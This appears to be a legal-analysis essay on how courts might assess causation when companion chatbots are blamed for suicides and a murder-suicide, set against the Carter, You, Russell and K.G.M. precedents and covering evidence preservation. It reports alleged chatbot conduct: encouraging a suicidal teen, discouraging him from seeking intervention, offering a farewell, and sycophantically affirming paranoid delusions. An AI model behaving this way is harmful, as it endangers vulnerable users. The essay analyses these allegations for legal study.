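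*Carter* is a reason to check, in a chatbot case, whether the user ever hesitated, told someone, or gave up the plan, and what the chatbot wrote next. The case for treating the final reply as a separate cause is much stronger if the user wavered, since otherwise the same words may have changed nothing. The chat log would often be better evidence than the prosecutors had in *Carter*, where nobody recorded the phone call and the main proof of the instruction was a text that Carter sent to a friend about two months later.

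The comparison is weaker in other respects. Moniz needed proof beyond reasonable doubt. A civil jury would only have had to find causation probable, and might have decided that the two weeks of messages were a substantial factor too. Carter also understood what Roy was about to do, whereas a company's recklessness, if there was any, would usually lie in design and testing decisions that its staff made long before the last night, without knowing that this user existed.

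### Commonwealth v. Inyoung You: the pattern

Alexander Urtula, a 22-year-old student at Boston College, died by suicide on the day of his graduation in May 2019. That October a grand jury indicted his girlfriend, Inyoung You, for involuntary manslaughter. Prosecutors said the couple had exchanged more than 75,000 text messages in the two months before his death, and that she had sent more than 47,000 of them, many abusive, with repeated demands that he kill himself. Rachael Rollins, then the district attorney, contrasted the case with *Carter*, relying on a sustained attack on Urtula's will rather than on one instruction.

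The last messages may even have discouraged the suicide. You's representatives gave the *Boston Globe* texts in which she begged Urtula to stop and contacted his brother shortly before he died. If those texts represent the final exchange, a harmful history ended with something close to a safe reply. A chatbot that isolated a user for five months and then offered a crisis line on the last evening would leave a similar record, and a reviewer who graded only its last message would judge the chatbot safe.

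Inyoung You pleaded guilty in December 2021 and received a suspended sentence with probation, so no jury decided whether the pattern caused the death. The case shows only that prosecutors were willing to charge on that theory and that a defendant chose not to fight it at trial. The prosecution also relied on allegations that she knew Urtula was depressed and used his condition to control him. A chatbot's replies might have a similar effect over time without any such purpose. They are also more likely to be affectionate than abusive, which makes the pattern harder to recognise as pressure.

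### The Molly Russell inquest: months of content

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In the six months before her death she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts, some 2,100 of which concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, found that she died from an act of self-harm "whilst suffering from depression and the negative effects of on-line content", and declined to record a verdict of suicide.

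In his reasons, Walker was more explicit about causation. He thought it likely that the material had harmed the mental health of a girl who was already depressed and whose age made her vulnerable, and that it "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way". This wording is close to California's "more than remote or trivial". Walker described how the platforms' algorithms could produce binges of images, clips and text, some of which Molly had not asked for, and how some of the content discouraged people from talking to those who might have helped. He did not look for a single decisive post.

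This finding shows that an official fact-finder can name a body of material as a contributing cause, alongside an existing illness, without ranking its parts. But an English inquest establishes how someone died and may not decide civil or criminal liability, so Walker did not have to find that any company was negligent or say what would have happened if the feeds had been different. The content was also one-way. A post about despair is the same for everyone who sees it, while a chatbot's message may answer what the user wrote seconds earlier. That could make a chatbot more dangerous than a feed, or safer, because it can also respond to signs of distress.

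### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube: years of design

The first jury verdict on social media addiction came in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. or Kaley, said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine (some reports say 11), and that compulsive use had worsened her depression, anxiety and distress about her body. She sued over features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, as the defendants.

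Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) contains the causal question: "Was Meta's negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?" The jurors answered yes, and gave the same answer for YouTube. They split 10 to 2 on liability and 9 to 3 on damages, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026). A verdict required nine of the twelve votes. The jurors awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube.

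Meta and Google argued that the plaintiff's family circumstances were the real cause. They pointed to alleged verbal and physical abuse at home, her father's departure when she was three and fears for a sister with an eating disorder. Meta added that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. But she had to prove only that social media was a substantial factor (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*), so a juror could accept nearly everything the defence presented about her childhood and still vote for her.

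The 70% and 30% divide responsibility between two companies that the jury had already found liable. They don't measure what made her ill, because they add up to 100 and assign no share to her family. The dollar figure isn't a causal estimate either. Two jurors told reporters that the panel had reached it by considering what an average person earns, what she had been through and what work she could now do.

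#### What the judge let the jury decide

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, therefore had to separate the effect of the apps' design from the effect of the posts. According to AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, jurors heard that they could not hold a company liable for allowing or recommending other people's content, but could hold it liable for a negligent feature that was a substantial factor in the harm.

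Before the trial, Meta asked Kuhl to rule on some 20 separate injuries, features and warnings. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) records that she refused on procedural grounds, because California judges can't use summary rulings to dispose of only parts of a claim. The case therefore went to the jury whole. Kuhl also rejected the argument that endless scrolling was harmless because it only led the plaintiff to content. The plaintiff had first chosen Instagram for its content, but that didn't settle the matter, because there was evidence that the way the app interacted with her "over time" had contributed to her injury. Kuhl concluded that the cause was a disputed fact for the jury to decide.

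The companies also tried to exclude the plaintiffs' scientific experts, arguing mainly that no expert could separate the harm done by features from the harm done by posts. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), Judge Kuhl answered that these experts were testifying to general causation, whether the platforms can cause such harm at all, and didn't have to show that content was harmless. Separating the two kinds of harm for one plaintiff was the jury's job. She admitted that this "may not be an easy task" but thought it similar to what juries already do. For example, if a wrongly dismissed employee was also going through a divorce, jurors have to decide how much of the employee's depression came from the dismissal.

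Kuhl relied on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), an appeal court's ruling about diesel exhaust and lymphoma. Under that ruling, an expert may infer causation even if no published study has reached the same conclusion. A judge should exclude reasoning that is plainly invalid and leave the rest to cross-examination. Kuhl let ten of the eleven proposed experts testify, though not about the companies' intentions, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025). In January 2026 she also admitted opinions on causation that doctors had formed while treating patients, as MLex's *Calif. judge draws evidentiary lines ahead of bellwether social-media trial* (2026) reports.

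The weakest part of Kuhl's reasoning concerns the many studies that linked social media use to poor mental health without regard to what people were viewing. She took these links to suggest that design was responsible, but a study that didn't record what people viewed can't distinguish the effect of scrolling from the effect of the content. Citing a study of total hours with a chatbot as evidence about a particular design feature would be the same mistake. Such a study may be good enough to put before a jury without settling whether the feature caused harm.

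#### Since the verdict

Kuhl denied both companies a new trial on 9 June 2026. She found "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Meta had argued that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's posts, not to the platform. *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform* (Huamani, 2026) reports that both companies filed notices of appeal in July. An appeal court could still reject the distinction between design and content that the whole verdict depends on.

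The Los Angeles cases have produced no second verdict to compare with the first. Kuhl ruled in April that jurors in later cases could hear evidence of other possible causes, including sexual assault, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) reports that the next trial was to combine the claims of two teenagers, but Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled with them, and Snap reached an agreement during jury selection.

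#### How far the verdict carries over to chatbots

Of these cases, *K.G.M.* is the closest to a claim about cumulative influence from a product. A jury accepted that years of exposure to a design could be a substantial factor in mental illness even though the plaintiff had a troubled childhood, and nobody had to identify the day the damage happened. A plaintiff with a long chat log and no shocking last message could make a similar argument.

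The verdict is much weaker evidence of how jurors would weigh a final reply, because the case had no equivalent of one. The plaintiff's illness developed over years, and she was alive to testify about it. After a death on a particular night, jurors would have to consider the user's own last decision and the law of superseding cause, which the Los Angeles jury could largely ignore.

The line between design and content would also be hard to draw for a chatbot. An endless feed works the same way whatever it contains, so a judge can tell jurors to consider the scrolling and disregard the posts. A chatbot's design reaches the user mainly through its words, so jurors told to disregard the words would have little left to judge. They may not have to disregard them, because Section 230 covers what other people post. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own system, so the company may find it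 harder to claim that protection. Jurors could then consider the final reply together with the months of conversation before it, whereas the jury in *K.G.M.* could not consider the posts in this way.

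## How the chatbot lawsuits argue causation

As of early December 2026, no court has decided on the merits whether a companion chatbot caused a user's death. The first prominent case settled before trial, and judges in the others have ruled only on preliminary questions. Most of what is publicly known about these cases is therefore allegation, and each side has chosen which messages to quote.

### Setzer: a last message that looks harmless

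Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. She alleges that her son started using the company's app in April 2023, withdrew from his family within months and quit his school basketball team. In his last exchange, in February 2024, he told a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* that he would come home to her, then asked, what if he could come home right now? The chatbot answered, "please do, my sweet king."

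Read alone, those lines are a romantic role-play that never mentions death. They look dangerous only alongside earlier conversations in which Setzer had told the character about his suicidal thoughts. Garcia alleges that the chatbot once asked whether he had a plan and, when he expressed doubts, told him they were no reason not to go through with it. On another occasion, the character told him it wouldn't let him hurt himself.

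Whether the final reply was bad depends partly on what was still in the context window. If the suicidal messages had dropped out, nothing left in it would have suggested that "come home" meant more than it would in any love story. The failure would then lie in how the company stored and used warning signs, and training the model to write better replies would not have fixed it.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about specific design features, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains. She dismissed claims of intentional infliction of emotional distress, Futurism reported, but kept Google and the founders in the case. A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes the alleged facts are true, so Conway decided only that Garcia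 could try to prove them and made no finding on causation. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing terms, so no jury considered whether the ten months or the last message mattered more.

### Raine: two readings of one chat log

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. His parents' suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

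The parents rely heavily on counts. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, their lawyers allege that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. OpenAI's moderation software allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Fortune (2025) reported the same three totals. The lawyers also describe an escalation:

| Alleged measure | Earlier | April 2025 |
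|---|---|---|
| Chats per day | A few dozen (January) | More than 300 |
| Flagged messages per week | 2 to 3 (December) | More than 20 |

The counts of suicide mentions, 213 by the user and 1,275 by ChatGPT, are weak evidence that ChatGPT pushed the subject. A chatbot usually writes longer messages than its user, and a reply that gives a suicide hotline number also mentions suicide.

The escalation is more informative, but it may not mean that the conversation became darker. Flagged messages rose roughly seven- to tenfold, and total use rose by about the same factor, so the share of messages about self-harm may have hardly changed. That would fit a claim that Raine received more and more of the same kind of conversation better than a claim that the chatbot's behaviour gradually changed. It would also fit an illness that was getting worse for other reasons and led him to use the chatbot more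 often.

#### A change in the rules

Raine's parents link the escalation to a change in OpenAI's instructions to ChatGPT. They allege that until May 2024 OpenAI told the model to refuse outright to discuss self-harm. On 12 February 2025, they say, the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations" instead. They allege that their son's use "skyrocketed" after that.

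This lets a jury compare what happened with a definite alternative, the same chatbot under its earlier rules. But one user's behaviour before and after a change can't show that the change was responsible. By the parents' own account, ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with Raine in January. OpenAI's records could provide a better test, because the company could check whether use also jumped in mid-February among other users who had talked about self-harm.

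#### The last night and an earlier message

Raine's parents allege in their complaint that in the final conversation, ChatGPT gave technical feedback on his method and told him, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it." They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software rated the self-harm risk of the last photograph he uploaded at 0%, despite months of related messages.

That night ChatGPT also referred to 1 August, the date Raine had named for his suicide. He died almost four months before that date. His parents could argue that the conversation brought his death forward, and that someone might have been able to help him in those months. OpenAI could reply that he had already decided to kill himself and that the date was never firm.

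Another alleged exchange may matter more to causation than anything ChatGPT wrote on the last night. Raine told ChatGPT he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to, and suggested that their conversation be "the first place where someone actually sees you." If the quotation is fair, he was hoping for an intervention, and a different reply might have led to one. As with Conrad Roy's hesitation in *Carter*, the outcome may still have been open. The exchange came before the final conversation, and it would have no special weight in a count of messages over seven months.

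#### OpenAI's answer

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI argued that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death, Claims Journal (2025) reported. The company's lawyers say ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted. They add that, by his own account to the chatbot, he had recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors for several years before he used it, and that people around him had ignored his recent cries for help. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, responded that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", including Raine, for breaking its terms of use.

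The total of more than 100 referrals doesn't show when they came or what else the same replies contained. A referral in December does little to offset encouragement in April, and a hotline number at the end of a harmful answer may not offset the rest of that answer. Someone reading the full log should therefore check whether referrals became rarer over time and what Raine did after each one. OpenAI submitted the transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't yet do this.

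Raine's cries for help suggest that other people's failures contributed to his death, but also that he was still looking for someone to respond, which supports his parents' claim that a better response could have saved him.

OpenAI's point about risk factors is an example of a broader objection, that suicide usually has many causes and blaming a chatbot arbitrarily singles out one. Suicide does usually have many causes, but California's substantial-factor test allows for other causes. The objection would defeat the claim if Raine would have died at about the same time without ChatGPT.

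The chat log alone isn't enough to establish how the boy was doing when he started using ChatGPT. His parents describe a hopeful student who asked about universities and medical careers in autumn 2024, while OpenAI describes years of suicidal thoughts. Both accounts could be true, since a boy asking about geometry has no particular reason to mention that he wants to die. Medical records and people who knew him before September 2024 would be better evidence of his condition than his early chats.

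### Shamblin: a farewell after the decision

Zane Shamblin, 23, died by suicide in July 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). At about four in the morning, he indicated to ChatGPT that it was time to end his life. Ayanian quotes the chatbot's reply, which included a farewell and the words "you did good."

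Almost anyone would call this a terrible reply, but its causal role is less clear because Shamblin had announced his decision before the chatbot wrote it. He might well have died even if ChatGPT had not answered, but he might have lived if it had urged him to wait and contact someone. The reply's effect therefore depends on whether it is compared with silence or with a good answer. A company that puts a chatbot in such conversations can reasonably expect a jury to compare it with a good answer, although the jury may still doubt that any reply at that point would have worked.

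The parents' claims rely on different parts of the log. The defect claims concern how ChatGPT behaved throughout, but the parents also rely on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, which requires them to identify particular messages. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, four of the first eight suits now in the coordinated San Francisco proceeding cite this law, and Shamblin's is the only one that also cites the manslaughter statute. Breaking a safety law can help prove that a defendant was careless, but the family still has to prove that the violation caused the death. Proving that the violation was deliberate is a further obstacle, since it isn't obvious whose intention counts when software writes the message.

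### Soelberg: one history and two deaths

On 5 August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours over several months talking to GPT-4o. ChatGPT allegedly affirmed his beliefs that a printer in the house was a surveillance device and that his mother had tried to poison him. It also allegedly told him that his enemies were "terrified of what happens if you succeed."

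Two estates have sued OpenAI. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, filed in state court in San Francisco in December 2025. Later that month Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, filed in federal court.

Neither estate has been able to publicly identify a final reply that urged violence. Fortune (2025) reported that the chats Soelberg had posted online show no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself, and the bank says OpenAI has declined to hand over the full history. The estates therefore argue mainly from cumulative influence. They say that, over months, ChatGPT built up a false picture of the world in which his mother was trying to kill him. If he believed this, he would not have needed a final reply urging him to violence.

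Lyons alleges that the deaths would not have happened but for Soelberg's "relationship" with ChatGPT, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. This causal claim is incomplete until she specifies the alternative to that relationship. If ChatGPT's replies had cast doubt on the poisoning story, he might have calmed down, or he might have stopped using it and counted it among his enemies. With no chatbot, he might have looked for confirmation elsewhere. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Lyons's lawyers blame ChatGPT's sycophancy and a memory feature that accumulated his earlier conversations. These allow a more precise comparison, because an expert could ask how the chatbot would have replied with either one changed.

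#### Why self-harm and harm to others may need different warnings

OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case, arguing that the state case would cover the same issues. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He was deciding only whether both cases could proceed, but he reasoned that whether GPT-4o encouraged delusions and violence in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged delusions and self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's.

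The difference is clearest in the failure-to-warn claim, which, as Seeborg explained, depends on what the company knew or should have known about the particular risk. OpenAI may have had plenty of evidence that some distressed users hurt themselves, but less that delusional users attack their relatives. A jury could then decide that OpenAI should have warned about the first danger but not the second.

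The two deaths also differ in who could have acted on a warning. Soelberg might have seen a notice in the app, but he trusted ChatGPT's assurance that he was sane and might have ignored it. His mother could have acted only if a warning had reached her. Hagens Berman, the firm representing his estate, stresses that relatives "remained unaware of the danger until it was too late." Each estate would need to show that warning someone would probably have changed what happened.

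The same months of messages could therefore be a legal cause of one death and not the other. Jurors might treat the killing as a crime that broke the chain of causation. Or they might accept that ChatGPT contributed to the killing but conclude that Soelberg killed himself because of what he had just done.

In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

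### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

Most of the state-court suits against OpenAI are now in one proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. Judge Stephen Murphy approved it on 3 February 2026 for twelve cases, including *Raine*, *Shamblin* and *First County Bank*. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported it and that the Raines and the bank opposed it. Murphy paused the cases until a permanent judge could take over.

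In July, lawyers told the court that the proceeding, then about two dozen suits, could grow to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits before him (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). Schulman does not appear to have ruled yet on whether the complaints are legally sufficient, chosen test cases to try first, or set a trial date.

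Coordinating the cases allows a court to settle shared questions once, such as what OpenAI knew and whether GPT-4o could cause this kind of harm. The lawyers who requested coordination argued that common issues outweigh individual differences, partly because the eight original cases involve the same version of the same product. Five of those cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In the other three, the users are alive and can testify about how the chatbot affected them, as K.G.M. did in the social media trial. Each plaintiff will still have to prove specific causation, because a shared ruling can't establish how a particular person was affected by their conversations.

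The newer suits also include claims about gradual influence that a log could support or undermine. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports his father's claim that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. The count alone is weak evidence, since a boy reading about Stoic philosophy might have used those words himself. The more important allegation is that ChatGPT brought up existential ideas unprompted after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. An investigator could check this by finding who introduced each idea and whether Mathias had shown interest in it before.

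A central dispute for Schulman is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a "software-based service", which would put it outside strict product liability. If he agrees, the families could still sue for negligence. They have to prove causation under either theory.

Product claims also raise the question of what a safer design would have been. A chatbot's individual replies don't come from particular lines of code, as National Law Review points out, and developers admit that they often can't explain why a model produced certain words. That makes it harder to trace a harmful reply to one design decision. But an expert can still test, without understanding the model's inner workings, whether a version with different instructions or no memory would have answered differently.

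### Whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech

Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, regardless of any harm it had caused. The company compared the case to earlier suits over songs, films and video games that courts had dismissed. It said users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes.

Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." She later refused to send the question to an appeal court early, and the case settled before any appeal court could consider it.

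The companies still have a good reply to her reasoning. If the right belongs to listeners, it may not matter that no human composed the words. People ask chatbots about religion, politics and their own despair, and a rule that made companies liable for every dark conversation would probably lead them to shut down many helpful ones. The families answer that they are suing over design choices such as memory, flattery and missing safeguards, and are not asking courts to ban any idea. Their answer is persuasive for a missing warning or a failure to alert a parent, but less so for flattery, because flattery consists of words.

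The dispute over whether chatbot output is speech could change how much weight a court gives to each part of a chat log. If courts decide that it is, the months of affection and gloomy philosophy would probably receive strong protection. A reply that helps one identified person carry out a suicide would receive less, as in Minnesota's *Melchert-Dinkel* case. Plaintiffs would then have a legal reason to build their cases around the final exchange, even if the earlier conversations did more harm. They could still use those conversations to show that the harm was foreseeable.

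### Claims that need less proof about one person

State attorneys general can sue without proving why anyone died. Florida brought the first state suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims, particularly to parents, that its harmful products were safe.

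Under consumer-protection laws, a state generally has to prove that a company's statements or practices were deceptive or unfair, and it can often win penalties without showing that they injured a particular consumer. Unlike in *Raine*, the purpose of stories of suicide and delusion here is to show that the product was riskier than advertised, so a state could lose the argument about one death and still win its case. It would still need some evidence that the danger was real, and OpenAI can argue that general assurances about safety are too vague to be false. The states also accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to build dependency, which is a claim about cumulative influence on users in general rather than on a particular person.

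A family could use evidence from a state's case, but would still have to connect it to their own relative's chat log.

Some newer laws regulate companion chatbots directly. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. New York has a similar law, which its attorney general enforces with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A regulator can prove that a company had no protocol, or that the reminders never appeared, without having to show how months of conversation affected a user.

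SB 243 lets private plaintiffs recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but only if they suffered an injury "as a result of" a violation. The law came too late for Setzer, Raine, Shamblin and Soelberg, who all died before it took effect. A family suing under it over a later death would still have to prove causation, but they could compare what happened with what would probably have happened if the company had followed the required protocol, which is a clearer comparison than most plaintiffs have had so far.

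## Securing a complete record

A chat log records what the user and the chatbot wrote to each other. To judge what would have changed if the final reply or the earlier conversation had been different, an investigator also needs to know what produced each reply, what the company knew, and what else was happening in the user's life. The company holds much of this information and may delete some of it within weeks.

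### What to collect

Some of these records make it possible to run a replay test, in which someone takes a real conversation up to some point, changes or removes parts of it, gives it to a model, and scores the model's next reply.

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Time of every message, with its time zone | Ordering events; finding gaps, night-time use and sudden increases |
| Exact model version behind every reply | Telling chatbot drift from a software update; choosing the model for a replay test |
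| System instructions, by date | Checking which persona and safety rules applied |
| Stored memories, with every edit | Finding what carried over from earlier conversations |
| Deleted, edited and regenerated messages | Establishing what the user read, and what they rejected |
| Automated safety flags and the staff response | Judging what the company could foresee and when it could have stepped in |
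| Product changes, and when each reached this account | Comparing behaviour before and after a change |

Overlooking time zones can put events in the wrong order. Many servers record times in UTC, so a message sent from California at 12:10 a.m. in April has the timestamp 07:10. An investigator who reads that as local time could conclude that the message came after a phone call when it came before.

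A product name doesn't identify a model precisely enough. The lawyers who sought coordination of the ChatGPT cases treated GPT-4o as one version, but OpenAI updated it several times under that name. In April 2025, it withdrew one update within days because the model had become too sycophantic. The model can also change during a conversation. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*, report that OpenAI now routes sensitive conversations to safer models.

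Many chatbots let a user who dislikes a reply ask for another, so a complete record includes the rejected replies. If someone rejected three cautious replies and kept the fourth, a transcript with only the fourth makes the chatbot seem more likely to agree than it was and hides how hard the user was pushing.

The most useful record would be the full text in the context window for each reply. For instance, the missing persona that Fraile Navarro traced could not be seen in the transcript. If the company didn't store that text, an expert can try to rebuild it from the instructions, memories and turns, but the result is an estimate.

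*Doe v. OpenAI* illustrates why the staff response to a flag belongs on the list. The plaintiff alleges that GPT-4o fed the delusions of an ex-boyfriend who was stalking her. According to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), OpenAI deactivated his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and upheld the decision on appeal. The next day it restored his access and apologised for the inconvenience. She learned of this only because he had blind-copied her on his emails to OpenAI. In November she reported him to the company by name, and it called her report "extremely serious and troubling."

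Those emails and reports would not appear in a chat log, but they let a court examine causation by asking what the man would have done between August and his arrest in January if OpenAI had kept the account closed.

### How a partial record misleads

An excerpt from the last night alone can exaggerate the final reply's influence. The reader sees an alarming message followed by a death, and can't tell whether the chatbot had written much the same thing on forty earlier nights, after which the user went to work as usual. If it had, the final message alone is a less likely explanation for the death, and something else about that night, or a build-up over all forty-one, is a more likely one.

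A total count of referrals without dates can make a chatbot's safeguards look more effective than they were. Suppose a chatbot refers a user to a crisis line 100 times in four months. In the first two months, the user writes 100 messages about suicide and gets 80 referrals. In the last two months, the user writes 400 and gets 20. The referral rate has fallen from 80% to 5%, and the total hides that drop.

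Totals also depend on what people count. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, while The Washington Post counted 74 warnings against suicide, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. Both could be right, because a warning is not the same as a referral. A passage quoted by Currier (2025) explains that the Post relied on an analysis of the account that the family's lawyers had shared. OpenAI objects that the family's original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats. Only the sealed transcripts could settle the matter.

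Sometimes the user chose which conversations are available. Collins and colleagues note that Stein-Erik Soelberg posted several hours of video in which he scrolled through his conversations with ChatGPT. The videos show no talk of killing his mother, but this proves little because he chose what to film. A user hiding a plan might leave out or delete the conversations that matter most.

Even a complete download from the user's account may lack the stored memories or the system instructions, or give a model's general name without the exact version.

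### Who can obtain the log

Bereaved families often discover the conversations by chance, on a device they manage to unlock. Matthew Raine (2025) told the US Senate that his family got into his son Adam's phone about a week after Adam died, expecting to find bullying or trouble on social media. Laura Reiley learned only after a search of her daughter Sophie's laptop that Sophie had used ChatGPT as a therapist for five months, according to an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

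A family without the device or password has a weaker legal position than it might expect. The US Stored Communications Act limits what online providers may disclose from private messages. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017), Massachusetts's highest court held that the Act lets a provider release a dead person's emails if the estate's representative consents. According to the personal website veda.ng, the ruling allowed Yahoo to release the emails but did not require it to.

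Most states have also adopted a model law on executors' access to digital accounts. It gives priority to instructions the user left through the provider's own tool, then to the will, then to the provider's terms of service. According to veda.ng, OpenAI has no such tool, and a will that mentions only Gmail does not give an executor access to a ChatGPT account. Teenagers rarely have a will. The site assumes that chats and stored memories count as protected messages under the 1986 Act. A court might disagree, since Congress wrote the Act long before people exchanged messages with a company's own software.

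The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets users demand a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. It doesn't cover people who have died, but each country can make its own rules for their data.

A family has a better chance of getting the full chat record if it sues the company, because a defendant normally has to hand over relevant evidence, though the company may still resist. The estate of Soelberg's mother alleges that OpenAI withheld his full chat history by citing a separate confidentiality agreement, according to Dataconomy's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother and kill himself* (2025). Terms of service can create further obstacles. According to a written question from the Senate to Raine, some AI companies' terms force disputes into arbitration and call users' chat logs "proprietary data."

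Courts can move quickly when someone is still in danger. In *Doe*, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to give the man's chat logs to the plaintiff's lawyers by 17 April 2026, eight days after she sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). He was alive and had not sued anyone, so his privacy interest was stronger than a dead user's would usually be. But the plaintiff wanted the logs to protect herself from him, and a family investigating a past death can't claim the same urgency.

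The most detailed rulings on chatbot records come from a copyright case that The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs. OpenAI had argued that no court would make Google hand over "millions of irrelevant Gmail messages", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*.

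Susskind explains in *Discoverability of AI Data* (2026) that Wang applied the ordinary rules for electronic evidence. Wang found the logs relevant and the burden of producing them proportionate, and relied on anonymisation and a confidentiality order to protect users. She refused OpenAI's request for the newspaper's own AI logs because they had little to do with the central issue and reviewing more than 80,000 entries for legal privilege could have cost over $1 million.

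By that reasoning, the log of one user who has died should be an easy case, since it is central to the dispute and relatively small. But anonymisation wouldn't help much, because investigators have to match the log to a known person's life. They would need a confidentiality order instead. The copyright ruling may be more useful for obtaining other users' logs, such as those needed to test the effect of OpenAI's February 2025 rule change.

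### Deletion and retention

Willison writes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that OpenAI's policy had been to keep temporary chats for 30 days. On 13 May 2025 Wang ordered the company to keep all output it would otherwise have deleted. The order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and business customers whose contracts provide for no data retention, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. Willison (2025) reports that Wang lifted the general duty that October, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

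These dates could affect the chatbot lawsuits. Zane Shamblin died in July 2025 and Soelberg in August, both while the order was in force, so any chats they deleted that summer may still exist. Raine died on 11 April. If the 30-day limit also applied to chats that users deleted, OpenAI could have erased the last of his deleted chats by 11 May, two days before the order.

An order to preserve data doesn't guarantee that the data will be there. The news publishers have asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The law firm Anderson Kill points out that the 20 million logs in that case left out temporary and deleted chats, so a sample like that would be a poor guide to what people tell a chatbot when they want no record of it.

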